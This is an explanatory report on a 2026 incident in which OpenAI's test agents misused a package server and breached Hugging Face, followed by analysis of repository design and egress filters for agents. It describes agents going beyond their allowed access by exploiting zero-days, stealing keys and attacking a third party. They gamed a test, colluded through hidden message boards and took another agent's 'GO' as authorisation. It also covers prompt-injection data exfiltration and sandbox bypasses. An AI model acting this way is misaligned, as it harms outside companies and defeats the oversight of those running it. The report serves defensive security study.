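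Agents in a separate research task went online through WebCache on the same day. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had publicly exposed and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, which happened six weeks later.

OpenAI began training another experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model was designed to be highly persistent, and it could read the messages that earlier agents had left on Artifactory. It appears to be the internal research model that later did most of the damage.

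The misuse became much more serious when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, agents taking the test found a privilege-escalation zero-day in Artifactory that let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created two administrator accounts the same evening and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. The first confirmed command ran on 29 June. By then the agents were also using the board to exchange credentials and working techniques, so later agents could build on what the others had found.

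### The outage and the restart

By 4 July, so many agents were using Artifactory that it stopped working. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and the plugins, which together indicated that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board.

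The repairs partly worked. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, an agent used it to open a public website. Agents that tried to regain administrator rights on 9 July failed.

That afternoon an agent also started a new message board by creating folders on the server and writing its messages in the folder names. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but this did not stop the agent because the server accepted these requests without a login.

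The model behind the new board had been in training while the first board and the earlier internet access existed. Wiping the server deleted the agents' notes but could not undo what the model had learned. A company that finds its agents misusing a tool during training may therefore have to examine the model as well as repair the tool.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, some of which its creators suspect are impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. This pattern resembles what happened with the impossible spreadsheet task in May, but these agents had far more time and were taking a hacking test.

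METR, working with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the public internet, and used it as a base for what followed. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. One agent had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and on 10 July it found 14 user credentials in a public dataset there. All 14 allowed changes to their users' accounts, and the agent posted them on the board.

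The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw in Hugging Face's data-processing service and revealed credentials for its production systems. They then used a template-injection flaw to run their own commands, and eventually ran code on 41 of the service's production workers. They went from the first worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Most of these agents ran on the internal research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

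By 13 July the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft pull request, which started the project's build pipeline. The change never reached a release. If it had, the intrusion might have become a supply-chain attack on users of Hugging Face's software.

The intrusion could not have helped the agents pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the answers they needed by improper means, but believed the scorer would reject them for that reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

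The messages on the board influenced what agents did. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. In prompt injection, an outsider usually plants the text, but here another OpenAI agent wrote it. The message worked because the first agent did not ask whether the second had the authority to give permission. Other agents read the same board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left.

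Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications it hosts, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be related to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym, and the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and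 reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### A false image under a trusted name

Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems during the same days. Artifactory stored container images as well as packages. A container starts from its image, a bundle of files and programs, so whoever controls the image controls what the container runs.

Each agent taking ExploitGym had to break into a target container. From 9 July, one agent tried to make its target start from an image it had created, which would have given it control of the target without solving the task. Related agents published the false image on an outside storage service, using an account whose credentials had leaked. The agent then exploited a zero-day in Artifactory that allowed cache poisoning, the kind of attack that exposed Cline's publishing tokens. As a result, Artifactory held the false image under the name of a trusted CyberGym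 image.

OpenAI confirmed that the false image had replaced the trusted one in the cache. It found no evidence that any workload (a training or testing job) had fetched or run the false image, and it says the attempt played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But if OpenAI's systems had created or restarted a suitable target container while the false image was in place, they could have fetched and run it automatically. Other tests that requested the trusted image could also have received the false one. As with the tampered Cursor downloads, comparing the image with the original would normally have exposed the swap.

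On 13 July the agents used a package to attack the package server itself, whereas most malicious packages harm the machine that installs them. The agents had Artifactory fetch a malicious Ruby package from the same outside account, and an unsafe-deserialisation flaw in how the server processed it let them run code there. They then stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials.

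### What needed a vulnerability and what did not

Several of the agents' steps on Artifactory worked without a zero-day, although news reports have concentrated on the zero-days. The table lists the main steps and what each relied on.

| Date | What agents did on Artifactory | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left notes for other agents | A valid shared credential |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Server-side request forgery |
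| 26 June | Became administrators | Privilege escalation (zero-day) |
| 8 July | Left notes on the rebuilt server | Requests the server accepted without a login |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again | Server-side request forgery |
| From 9 July | Replaced a trusted image in the cache | Cache poisoning (zero-day) |
| 13 July | Ran code on the server and stole its signing key | Unsafe deserialisation (zero-day) |
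| 19 July | Became administrators again | The stolen signing key |

JFrog could fix the flaws in its product once it knew of them, but it could not stop OpenAI's agents from storing notes with a credential that let them store files. OpenAI could have prevented that by giving each agent its own read-only credential, since most installs only need to read packages. This would have made the first message board much harder to build, although the board of 8 July shows that the server also had to refuse requests from users who had not logged in.

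The agents in the last row, from 19 July, ran on a different internal model and had not taken part in the theft of the signing key. They needed no new flaw, because they found the key and working code for using it in a part of the cache that anyone could read without a login. Fixing the flaw of 13 July would not have kept them out unless OpenAI had also replaced the key, and the company did not yet know that the key had been stolen.

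The notes also made the zero-days more dangerous, because an agent that found a flaw could post the method and hundreds of others could use it within hours. When an agent finds a flaw in an isolated test, the knowledge normally stays there. OpenAI could not have known about the zero-days beforehand, but it could have discovered that its agents were writing to a shared server, as one of its teams did.

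### Signals that OpenAI missed

That team noticed activity on the message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged earlier that month, more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI has not said what the team did with the information.

The clearest warning came on 27 June, the day after agents first became administrators, when a monitoring tool detected something inside the research environment scanning for open network ports. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was also using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

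OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. The reason may be that scanning looked like normal work for an agent taking ExploitGym, a test that is supposed to produce attacks. If so, the staff needed to ask which machines the agent was scanning, because the test involves attacking an assigned target, not using the package server to explore the company's network.

Stopping the run would not have been enough to prevent the July intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched after the restart. But a full investigation on 27 June would probably have found the administrator accounts eight days earlier, before the first confirmed command ran on the server. It might also have led OpenAI to keep the tests offline until it understood how the agents were communicating.

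The outage gave OpenAI another chance on 5 July. The responders recognised that somebody had taken over the server and repaired it. OpenAI says its detection and response leaders did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The responders to the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people who decided to resume testing. They therefore treated the case as a damaged server and restarted the tests within two days.

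OpenAI published a technical report and a summary on 26 August. The report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". "Should have" fits the events of 27 June better, because on that day staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing and still let them continue.

OpenAI also has software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but it did not use it on the July tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the software's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI now expects staff who receive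 the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run, if a port scan counted as serious enough.

### How the two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, from a combination of signals in its security records, which it sorts through using language models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

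On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of its data had been affected, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its systems by then.

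The alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, was about unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. They also exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system to break out of a container, and created a new administrator account on Artifactory. Staff deleted that account early the next morning. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

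On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on the outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. While investigating that intrusion, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

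Neither company could identify the whole incident from its own records. Hugging Face could see that an attacker came from a cloud application but not which model was behind the attack, while OpenAI could see the damage to its server but not where the agents had gone next. Comparing the evidence afterward revealed the link. OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face, three days earlier, had not revealed it because OpenAI did not yet have any suspicious credentials to compare.

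### The first containment measures

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the Artifactory server) that agents had used to exchange messages. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six groups of containers that the agents had started. A single repair would probably not have been enough, since an agent that lost one account could have used another.

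OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. It moved every research workload of this kind into a stricter sandbox and at first refused all outbound connections. Staff cut off the research environment's access to Artifactory and then removed the server from that environment. This closed the route that agents had used since May and put any undiscovered flaws in the server out of their reach, but it also took away their normal way to install packages. OpenAI acknowledged that the new restrictions would slow research. It has since started to redesign the network around these environments.

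By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal research models involved and locked away their weights, the files that contain a trained model. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the intrusion. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut it down. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still pausing some work and had delayed its next model, Astra.

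During the incident, the agents used four accounts on four other services that OpenAI did not control, accessing them all with credentials that were already public. They used one account as a relay and another to store stolen data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI notified the services' owners and reported no sign of wider damage to the services. It also found a few accounts that agents had used during other tests.

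## Why artifact repositories did not expect hostile clients

OpenAI installed JFrog's Artifactory to deliver packages, but OpenAI's agents used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and run their own code. OpenAI's setup made some of this possible, but Artifactory also had flaws that were present in other customers' copies. JFrog built Artifactory mainly to protect companies from unreliable registries and bad packages, and seems to have worried less about the machines that connect to it.

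### What Artifactory is for

An artifact repository keeps copies of public packages, so builds run faster and can continue when the public registry is slow or offline. JFrog keeps improving this part of the product. According to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog sped up searches for Python packages and added protection against a single activity overloading the server in July 2026.

The server also gives an organisation one place to see what software it uses. In a passage quoted by the security company NetSPI, JFrog describes Artifactory as the single solution for storing and managing packages, containers, AI models and other files. Artifactory can record which packages went into each build.

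Companies also use Artifactory to screen packages from outside. JFrog sells two add-ons for this. Xray scans packages, and Curation blocks those that break a company's rules. In August 2026, JFrog released Package Traffic Controller to customers who run their own servers. The tool catches developers' direct downloads from public registries and redirects them through Artifactory, so that the same rules apply.

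A company can do all of this without considering what a client might do to the server.

### Trusted clients and shared credentials

Until recently, the typical client was an employee or a build job. A build job makes much the same requests every day. An employee could look for flaws in the server, but that takes skill and time, and getting caught could mean dismissal or prosecution. A capable agent may have the skill and the time, and it does not risk dismissal.

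JFrog built logins, roles and permissions into Artifactory, so it did not assume that every client was honest, but many of these checks had gaps. JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. The most common weakness, in 14 of the 43, was missing authorisation, where the server carried out a request without checking whether the user had permission to make it. An attacker needed only an ordinary account to exploit most of the flaws. At least seven required no login, though often only under particular settings.

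The flaws appeared more slowly than the jump from 20 to 43 suggests. NetSPI found two of them, and JFrog had fixed both in a version older than its 26 May release but did not publish the advisories until 12 August. Missing authorisation is also a common programming error, so it does not prove that JFrog ignored hostile users. But it left many flaws that a persistent client could exploit with an ordinary login.

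OpenAI chose to give many containers the same login, even though it wanted its network controls to show which model had done what. Artifactory can issue narrower credentials, and JFrog has been making them easier to use. Since October 2026, JFrog's setup tool has created a read-only token for downloading agent plugins, and JFrog tells customers who set up these downloads earlier to replace their tokens. Another October change makes it easier to give a build job short-lived access to only the repositories it needs.

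Sharing a login matters less when the clients are fixed build jobs, which don't leave each other messages. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) acknowledges that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory. It advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

### Files that are not packages

The agents could leave notes because Artifactory accepts many kinds of files. JFrog advertises this, so it was OpenAI that assumed the server would hold only packages.

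In October 2026 JFrog introduced a stricter rule for npm packages and turned it on by default for new repositories that hold a company's own packages. Each upload must follow a standard path containing the package's name and version. But the server still stores uploads that break the rule and only leaves them out of the package index, so an agent could still leave a note for another agent that knew where to look. Checking file contents would not have caught OpenAI's second message board either, because the agents wrote their messages in folder names.

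### A server that fetches on request

A package proxy's outside requests are hard to limit to legitimate ones. Six of the 43 advisories concern server-side request forgery, and most of the six involve code for specific repository types, including Terraform (a tool for setting up cloud services), Ansible (a similar tool) and Cargo (Rust's package manager).

A package can refer to files stored elsewhere, and the server must follow some of those references to deliver it. Each kind of package has its own rules for this, so JFrog's developers have to implement the same safety check correctly for each one. The 27 July release fixed three flaws in these checks and added support for three more kinds of package.

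That release also made Artifactory stricter about outside addresses in Terraform repositories. The server may now refuse an address until an administrator allows it. JFrog warned customers that this could interrupt downloads that had worked before. A desire to keep builds running smoothly may help explain why the server was more permissive earlier.

### Administrators' code and upstream packages

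Artifactory lets administrators install plugins, small programs that add features to the server. This is reasonable if only trusted staff can become administrators. But a flaw that gives someone else administrator rights also lets them run code on the server, as OpenAI's agents did in June. On 5 September JFrog turned off remote plugin installation by default. Administrators can still add plugins through the server's file system, but a stolen administrator login is no longer enough to install one.

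The screening tools are built on the assumption that danger comes from packages from outside the company and that Artifactory protects the company from them. A scanner normally checks whether a package would harm the person who installs it, but the Ruby package that OpenAI's agents used on 13 July did its damage while the server was processing it.

### Other developer tools

Other tools that agents use also depend on assumptions about their users. The table compares some of those assumptions with cases from 2026.

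| Tool or framework | What it assumes | A case that did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Package managers, such as npm | Somebody chose the package deliberately | Agents apparently requested a package name that a language model had invented |
| Build runners, such as GitHub Actions | Maintainers wrote the steps in advance | Cline's sorting agent could choose its own steps after reading a stranger's text |
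| Public registries, such as PyPI | Publishing takes enough effort to deter abuse | Claude Mythos 5 kept trying for more than 1,300 actions |
| SLSA | Users need protection from tampered software | OpenAI's agents attacked the server that supplied their packages |

SLSA is an industry framework for preventing tampering with software on its way from source code to users. Version 1.0, from 2023, lists threats such as unauthorised changes to source code, a compromised build system and a compromised package registry. The list covers the false image on OpenAI's server because it concerns what happened to the software, regardless of who was responsible. A machine that required valid provenance for the original image would probably have rejected the substitute.

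SLSA's list of threats does not cover a client that uses a registry to exchange messages or reach the internet, since neither involves tampering with software. SLSA was not meant to deal with such misuse, but a company that bases its threat model on SLSA alone will leave out this kind of client.

Sonatype Nexus, Cloudsmith and Pulp also fetch public packages on request and keep copies, so their makers face the same design questions as JFrog. The flaws in Artifactory were in JFrog's own code, so they are not evidence that the other products have the same flaws.

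### The July release and anonymous access

JFrog released version 7.161.15 on 27 July with fixes for nine vulnerabilities, and added the same fixes to an older release line. Press reports disagree about how many of the nine OpenAI found. *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with all nine. ToolsLib, an AI-assisted blog, repeats the news site BleepingComputer's count of eight.

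Vulnerability records can credit people for finding flaws even if a model helped. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, for example, credits Matthew Bryant of OpenAI. OpenAI also said its models found some of the flaws during its later review, so the total is not the number of flaws that agents used in the incident.

Artifactory has an anonymous access setting that lets people use the server without logging in. JFrog warned that if this setting was on, an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack. The setting has been off by default for new installations since versions 6.12.0 and 7.0.0, according to JFrog's *CVE-2021-3860*, and JFrog advises against using it in production.

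The warning is relevant to July, when OpenAI's rebuilt server accepted some requests without a login and agents used this to start their second message board. But customers with the setting off were not necessarily safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail* states that an ordinary logged-in user could also exploit one of the request-forgery flaws, and OpenAI's agents had a valid login in May and June.

Turning off anonymous access did not always work either, because one of the flaws NetSPI found could still give a visitor an anonymous user's credential. On 28 August JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that, with the default settings, could give administrator rights without a login to anyone who could reach the server over the network.

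### JFrog's case for fast repair

JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, because AI models will find unknown flaws faster than people did and vendors must fix them before attackers can use them. In an update on 5 August, JFrog cited OpenAI as an example and said that OpenAI had every fix in place within two days of the first incident.

JFrog does not date that event. The claim fits best with the outage late on 4 July, because OpenAI had a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. But OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw only on 6 July, and it protected the new server mainly with its own workarounds. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Agents were online through the new server within two days.

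The next table shows when JFrog released public fixes for the three kinds of flaw that OpenAI described as zero-days. OpenAI gives an official identifier only for the cache flaw, so the other two are matched by description.

| Weakness | First known use by OpenAI's agents | JFrog's public fix | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 26 June | 15 July | 19 |
| Cache poisoning | 9 July | 12 August | 34 |
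| Unsafe deserialisation | 13 July | 27 July | 14 |

JFrog could not begin work on a flaw until somebody reported it. It released a fix for the privilege-escalation flaw nine days after OpenAI's report, which is quick for a product that many companies run themselves. JFrog may have given OpenAI fixes before releasing them to everyone, since the two companies tested patches together. The public fix for the cache flaw, however, arrived a week after JFrog described OpenAI's system as fully patched.

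OpenAI had removed Artifactory from its research environment in July, so it did not depend on that last fix there, but other customers did. Customers on the older 7.146 line received seven releases with security fixes between 15 July and 28 August, about one every six days. JFrog installs updates for its cloud customers, but acknowledges that updating takes more effort for companies that run their own servers.

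Fast repair also does nothing about flaws that nobody has noticed. The agents had administrator rights on OpenAI's server for nine days before responders found the unauthorised account. Nor does fast repair address misuse that requires no flaw, such as the first message board. JFrog's advice to protect anything an agent can reach is more useful in such cases.

JFrog has also become more secretive about its fixes. Since September, customers have had to log in to get new releases, and on 26 October JFrog announced fixes for several serious flaws without describing them. JFrog says this protects customers who have not yet upgraded, because attackers can study a published fix to learn how the flaw works. But the secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how serious the flaws are or how quickly JFrog is repairing them.

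### Old mistakes or a new threat

The research company Forrester faults OpenAI for treating the sandbox boundary as reliable while pushing the models it was testing to overcome obstacles. Forrester sells advice on AI security, but the facts support its criticism. OpenAI made ordinary security mistakes when it relied on a complex server as a barrier, gave many agents the same login and let testing continue after a correct warning.

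Artifactory's history also gave OpenAI reasons for caution. JFrog had disclosed an unsafe-deserialisation flaw in 2022, then a privilege-escalation flaw and a cache-poisoning flaw in 2024, both reported by researchers at Apple and GitHub. An operator who read these advisories had good reason to expect more flaws of the same three classes, which are also the classes of the zero-days that OpenAI's agents later found.

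OpenAI partly agrees with its critics, writing that groups of agents do not change the basic rules of security and that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. But it argues that companies should stop assuming that a skilled attack needs constant human direction or is limited by human attention. This argument makes OpenAI's own failure look more excusable, so it deserves some scepticism.

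There is evidence for it, however. OpenAI found that the model that led the intrusion had increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training, especially when expected tools were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed and used them to change the time. It was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely.

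Such an agent also retests things that a person might take for granted. Axios describes a slide from OpenAI's Black Hat talk in which an agent finds that its ordinary login can lead to administrator rights. The agent noted that it had earlier assumed otherwise because of the user experience. An employee who saw no administrator menu would probably not have checked further.

The formula for the risk of an invented package name also shows why the number of agents matters. If each run has an independent chance *p* of finding and using a weakness, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 70% for 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents that METR counted on the message board. Runs of the same model tend to try similar things, so the real chance could be lower.

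The value of *p* depends heavily on how a company sets up its agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models taking ExploitGym were less than 1% as likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding agent. If *p* falls to 0.001%, the chance across 1,200 runs is about 1.2%. It returns to 70% at 120,000 runs, a number a large company might reach.

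JFrog puts the computing behind the incident at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single GPU. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, more than most attackers would spend on one target. Much of that computing probably had nothing to do with Artifactory, so finding the same flaws deliberately might cost much less. Other people are already using AI to find such flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68757* (2026) credits the discovery of a flaw in Artifactory's login handling to a researcher working with Claude.

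Persistent search also makes minor flaws more important. JFrog rated five of the nine flaws it fixed on 27 July as high severity and four as medium, but warned that an attacker could combine several of them into a critical attack. The cache flaw that let agents replace a trusted image also received only a medium rating. A security team that repairs the highest-rated flaws first could leave such a flaw open for weeks, which is riskier when hundreds of agents can look for ways to combine it with others.

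The critics are right about much of OpenAI's setup. For example, strict limits on where Artifactory could connect would have blocked much of what the agents did. But neither those limits nor separate read-only logins would have prevented the June privilege escalation, because the flaw let an ordinary user become an administrator.

OpenAI now designs its research systems assuming that any single service may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw. Other companies that give agents access to a package server have reason to do the same. In June 2026, a customer who had installed every update, turned off anonymous access and given each client its own login could still have been running a server with the critical flaw JFrog disclosed in August.

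## Filters on an agent's outbound connections

OpenAI had an egress filter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the filter blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July 2026. The agent then reached the internet through the package server, which the filter allowed it to contact. The filter had worked as intended, so a company that relies on one also needs to know what each permitted destination can reach.

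*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, points out that an agent needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that it can do harm through all three. An egress filter limits the network access and can also help protect the credentials.

A filter works regardless of why the agent makes a connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. As in the Nx attack, the instructions appeared to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that in such cases only limits on the agent's surroundings work, such as a filter that blocks the outgoing request.

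### The path of one request

If the agent with the spreadsheet job runs npm inside Claude Code's sandbox, the command has no direct route to the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. On Linux, it runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's own network. On macOS, the operating system blocks all connections except the one to a proxy, a program that passes on requests for other programs. The proxy runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox, so commands in the sandbox cannot reconfigure it.

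Claude Code gives npm the proxy's address through environment variables. npm sends its request to the proxy, which checks the registry's hostname against the allowlist. If the hostname is listed, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. Otherwise, the proxy refuses the connection or Claude Code prompts the user.

The proxy also looks up the IP address of a permitted name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. It needs this check because, like a package proxy, it makes requests on behalf of others and is therefore exposed to server-side request forgery. Codex has a similar check. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the check reduces but does not eliminate the risk from names that change their address, and advises users who face that threat to add controls at a lower level of the network.

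The environment variables only give a program the proxy's address, and many ordinary programs never read them. If the sandbox has another route out, such a program connects directly, bypassing the proxy. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* states that the company's domain filter depends by default on programs using the variables. Customers who want to enforce the filter must add a firewall rule that sends all traffic through the proxy.

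In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that ignores the proxy environment variables fails to connect. Most database drivers fail this way, even when their destination is on the allowlist. Anthropic suggests running such tools outside the sandbox, where no filter applies. A strict filter can therefore lead users to make broader exceptions than they need.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Some requests need a credential, for example to download a company's private packages. The proxy can add the credential as the request leaves the sandbox. In Anthropic's version, called masking, a command in the sandbox receives only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A malicious install script could copy the placeholder but couldn't use it elsewhere.

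OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, handles the key for the model service the same way. According to *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent sends its model requests to a local address, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds the key.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to replace a placeholder in it, and Claude Code does this only if the user turns on an experimental setting. Without that setting, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged, and the login fails but exposes nothing. More seriously, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold keys. If the user turns on the sandbox but lists no credentials, only the domain filter can stop those keys from being sent out.

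Masking protects a key from theft but not from misuse. If a user masks an npm publishing token and allows the proxy to send it to npm, the agent can still publish a package with it. The user should specify which host may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will supply the real value to any domain on the allowlist.

### Defaults and stated limits

The table compares six configurations, based on their makers' documentation. GitLab's remote agents use the same open-source sandbox software as Claude Code, as GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains.

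| Configuration | Network access by default | What a rule can match | A limit its maker states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, cloud | None while the agent works | Domain and request method | Setup scripts have full internet access |
| OpenAI Codex, on a developer's machine | None | Domain | Turning on the network without the separate filter gives unrestricted access |
| Claude Code sandbox | Sandbox off; once on, no domain is allowed in advance | Host and port | Covers shell commands only and does not inspect encrypted traffic |
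| GitLab remote agents | GitLab's own services and local addresses | Domain | Agents run unfiltered if the sandbox cannot start, unless an administrator requires it |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Package registries and other common download sites | Domain or web address path | Does not cover setup steps or tool servers |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | None | Program, host and port; optionally method and path | Only logs violations of method and path rules by default |

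The products differ most in whether an agent can install a new package without someone first allowing it. Copilot's agent can, because GitHub's recommended allowlist includes the package registries of 12 programming languages. Codex's cloud agent can only if the customer allows network access. Copilot's default is more convenient, but it leaves the choice of package to the agent.

GitHub says that its firewall covers common scenarios and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. When the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows reviewers the address and the command responsible. Since April 2026, companies have been able to set firewall rules centrally and stop individual projects from adding their own entries, as GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced.

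Several of these filters can turn off automatically. If a sandbox component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. GitLab's agents do the same but log a warning. A GitLab administrator can make the sandbox compulsory, but GitLab acknowledges that this does not guarantee sandboxing for a project that supplies its own container image, because the project then controls the program that GitLab checks for.

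When Claude Code runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, its sandbox allows connections to hosts that are not on the allowlist, unless someone has locked the list. A developer who uses that mode may therefore have the sandbox turned on but no working domain filter.

OpenShell is unusual in limiting which programs can reach each destination. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent to only specific package registries?* gives an example in which two Python package managers can reach PyPI but the agent cannot. The proxy uses the operating system to identify which program opened a connection, and blocks a program whose file has changed during the session. A script that the agent writes cannot use the package manager's access. But the agent can still run the package manager, and npm can publish packages as well as download them, so this rule does not replace a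 limit on uploads.

### What a domain name leaves out

A domain name identifies a site but not the account that receives the data. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor demonstrated this problem on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to send the user's files to somebody else's account on that service. The filter allowed the transfer because the domain was on the allowlist.

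Anthropic says it had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now regards each entry as permission to use everything the site offers, which in this case included uploading files to strangers' accounts. It fixed the flaw with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that Cowork session. This works because Anthropic issues the credential and knows which one to expect. A company that allows github.com can't check requests as simply, because its developers may have good reasons to use many different accounts there.

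Shared storage creates the same difficulty. Cursor tells customers to allow the exact address where its agents store screenshots and logs. It warns against allowing the whole region of Amazon's storage service, because that would also admit every other customer's storage there. Docker similarly warns about github.com, where anyone can post content.

The ready-made allowlists are broad by this standard. The preset for Codex's cloud version has about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com. GitLab's optional list has about 170 entries and covers Amazon's storage service much more widely than the entry Cursor warns against. GitLab keeps the list off by default and warns that data could leak through it. The spreadsheet job may need only the npm registry, so a preset can give the agent access to dozens of sites it doesn't need.

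A domain filter also depends on programs giving the true hostname. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist, a technique known as domain fronting.

### Rules for methods and paths

Each web request has a method, which indicates whether the request is meant to retrieve information or send it. OpenAI lets customers of Codex's cloud version restrict the agent to three methods meant for retrieving information, and OpenShell's read-only setting allows the same three. These methods are normally enough to install a package but not to publish one, so a read-only rule for PyPI would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from uploading its package.

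A path is the part of a web address after the domain. With a path rule, a company can allow connections to one project's folder on a server and block the rest. This partly solves the problem of shared sites, if the address shows whose folder it is.

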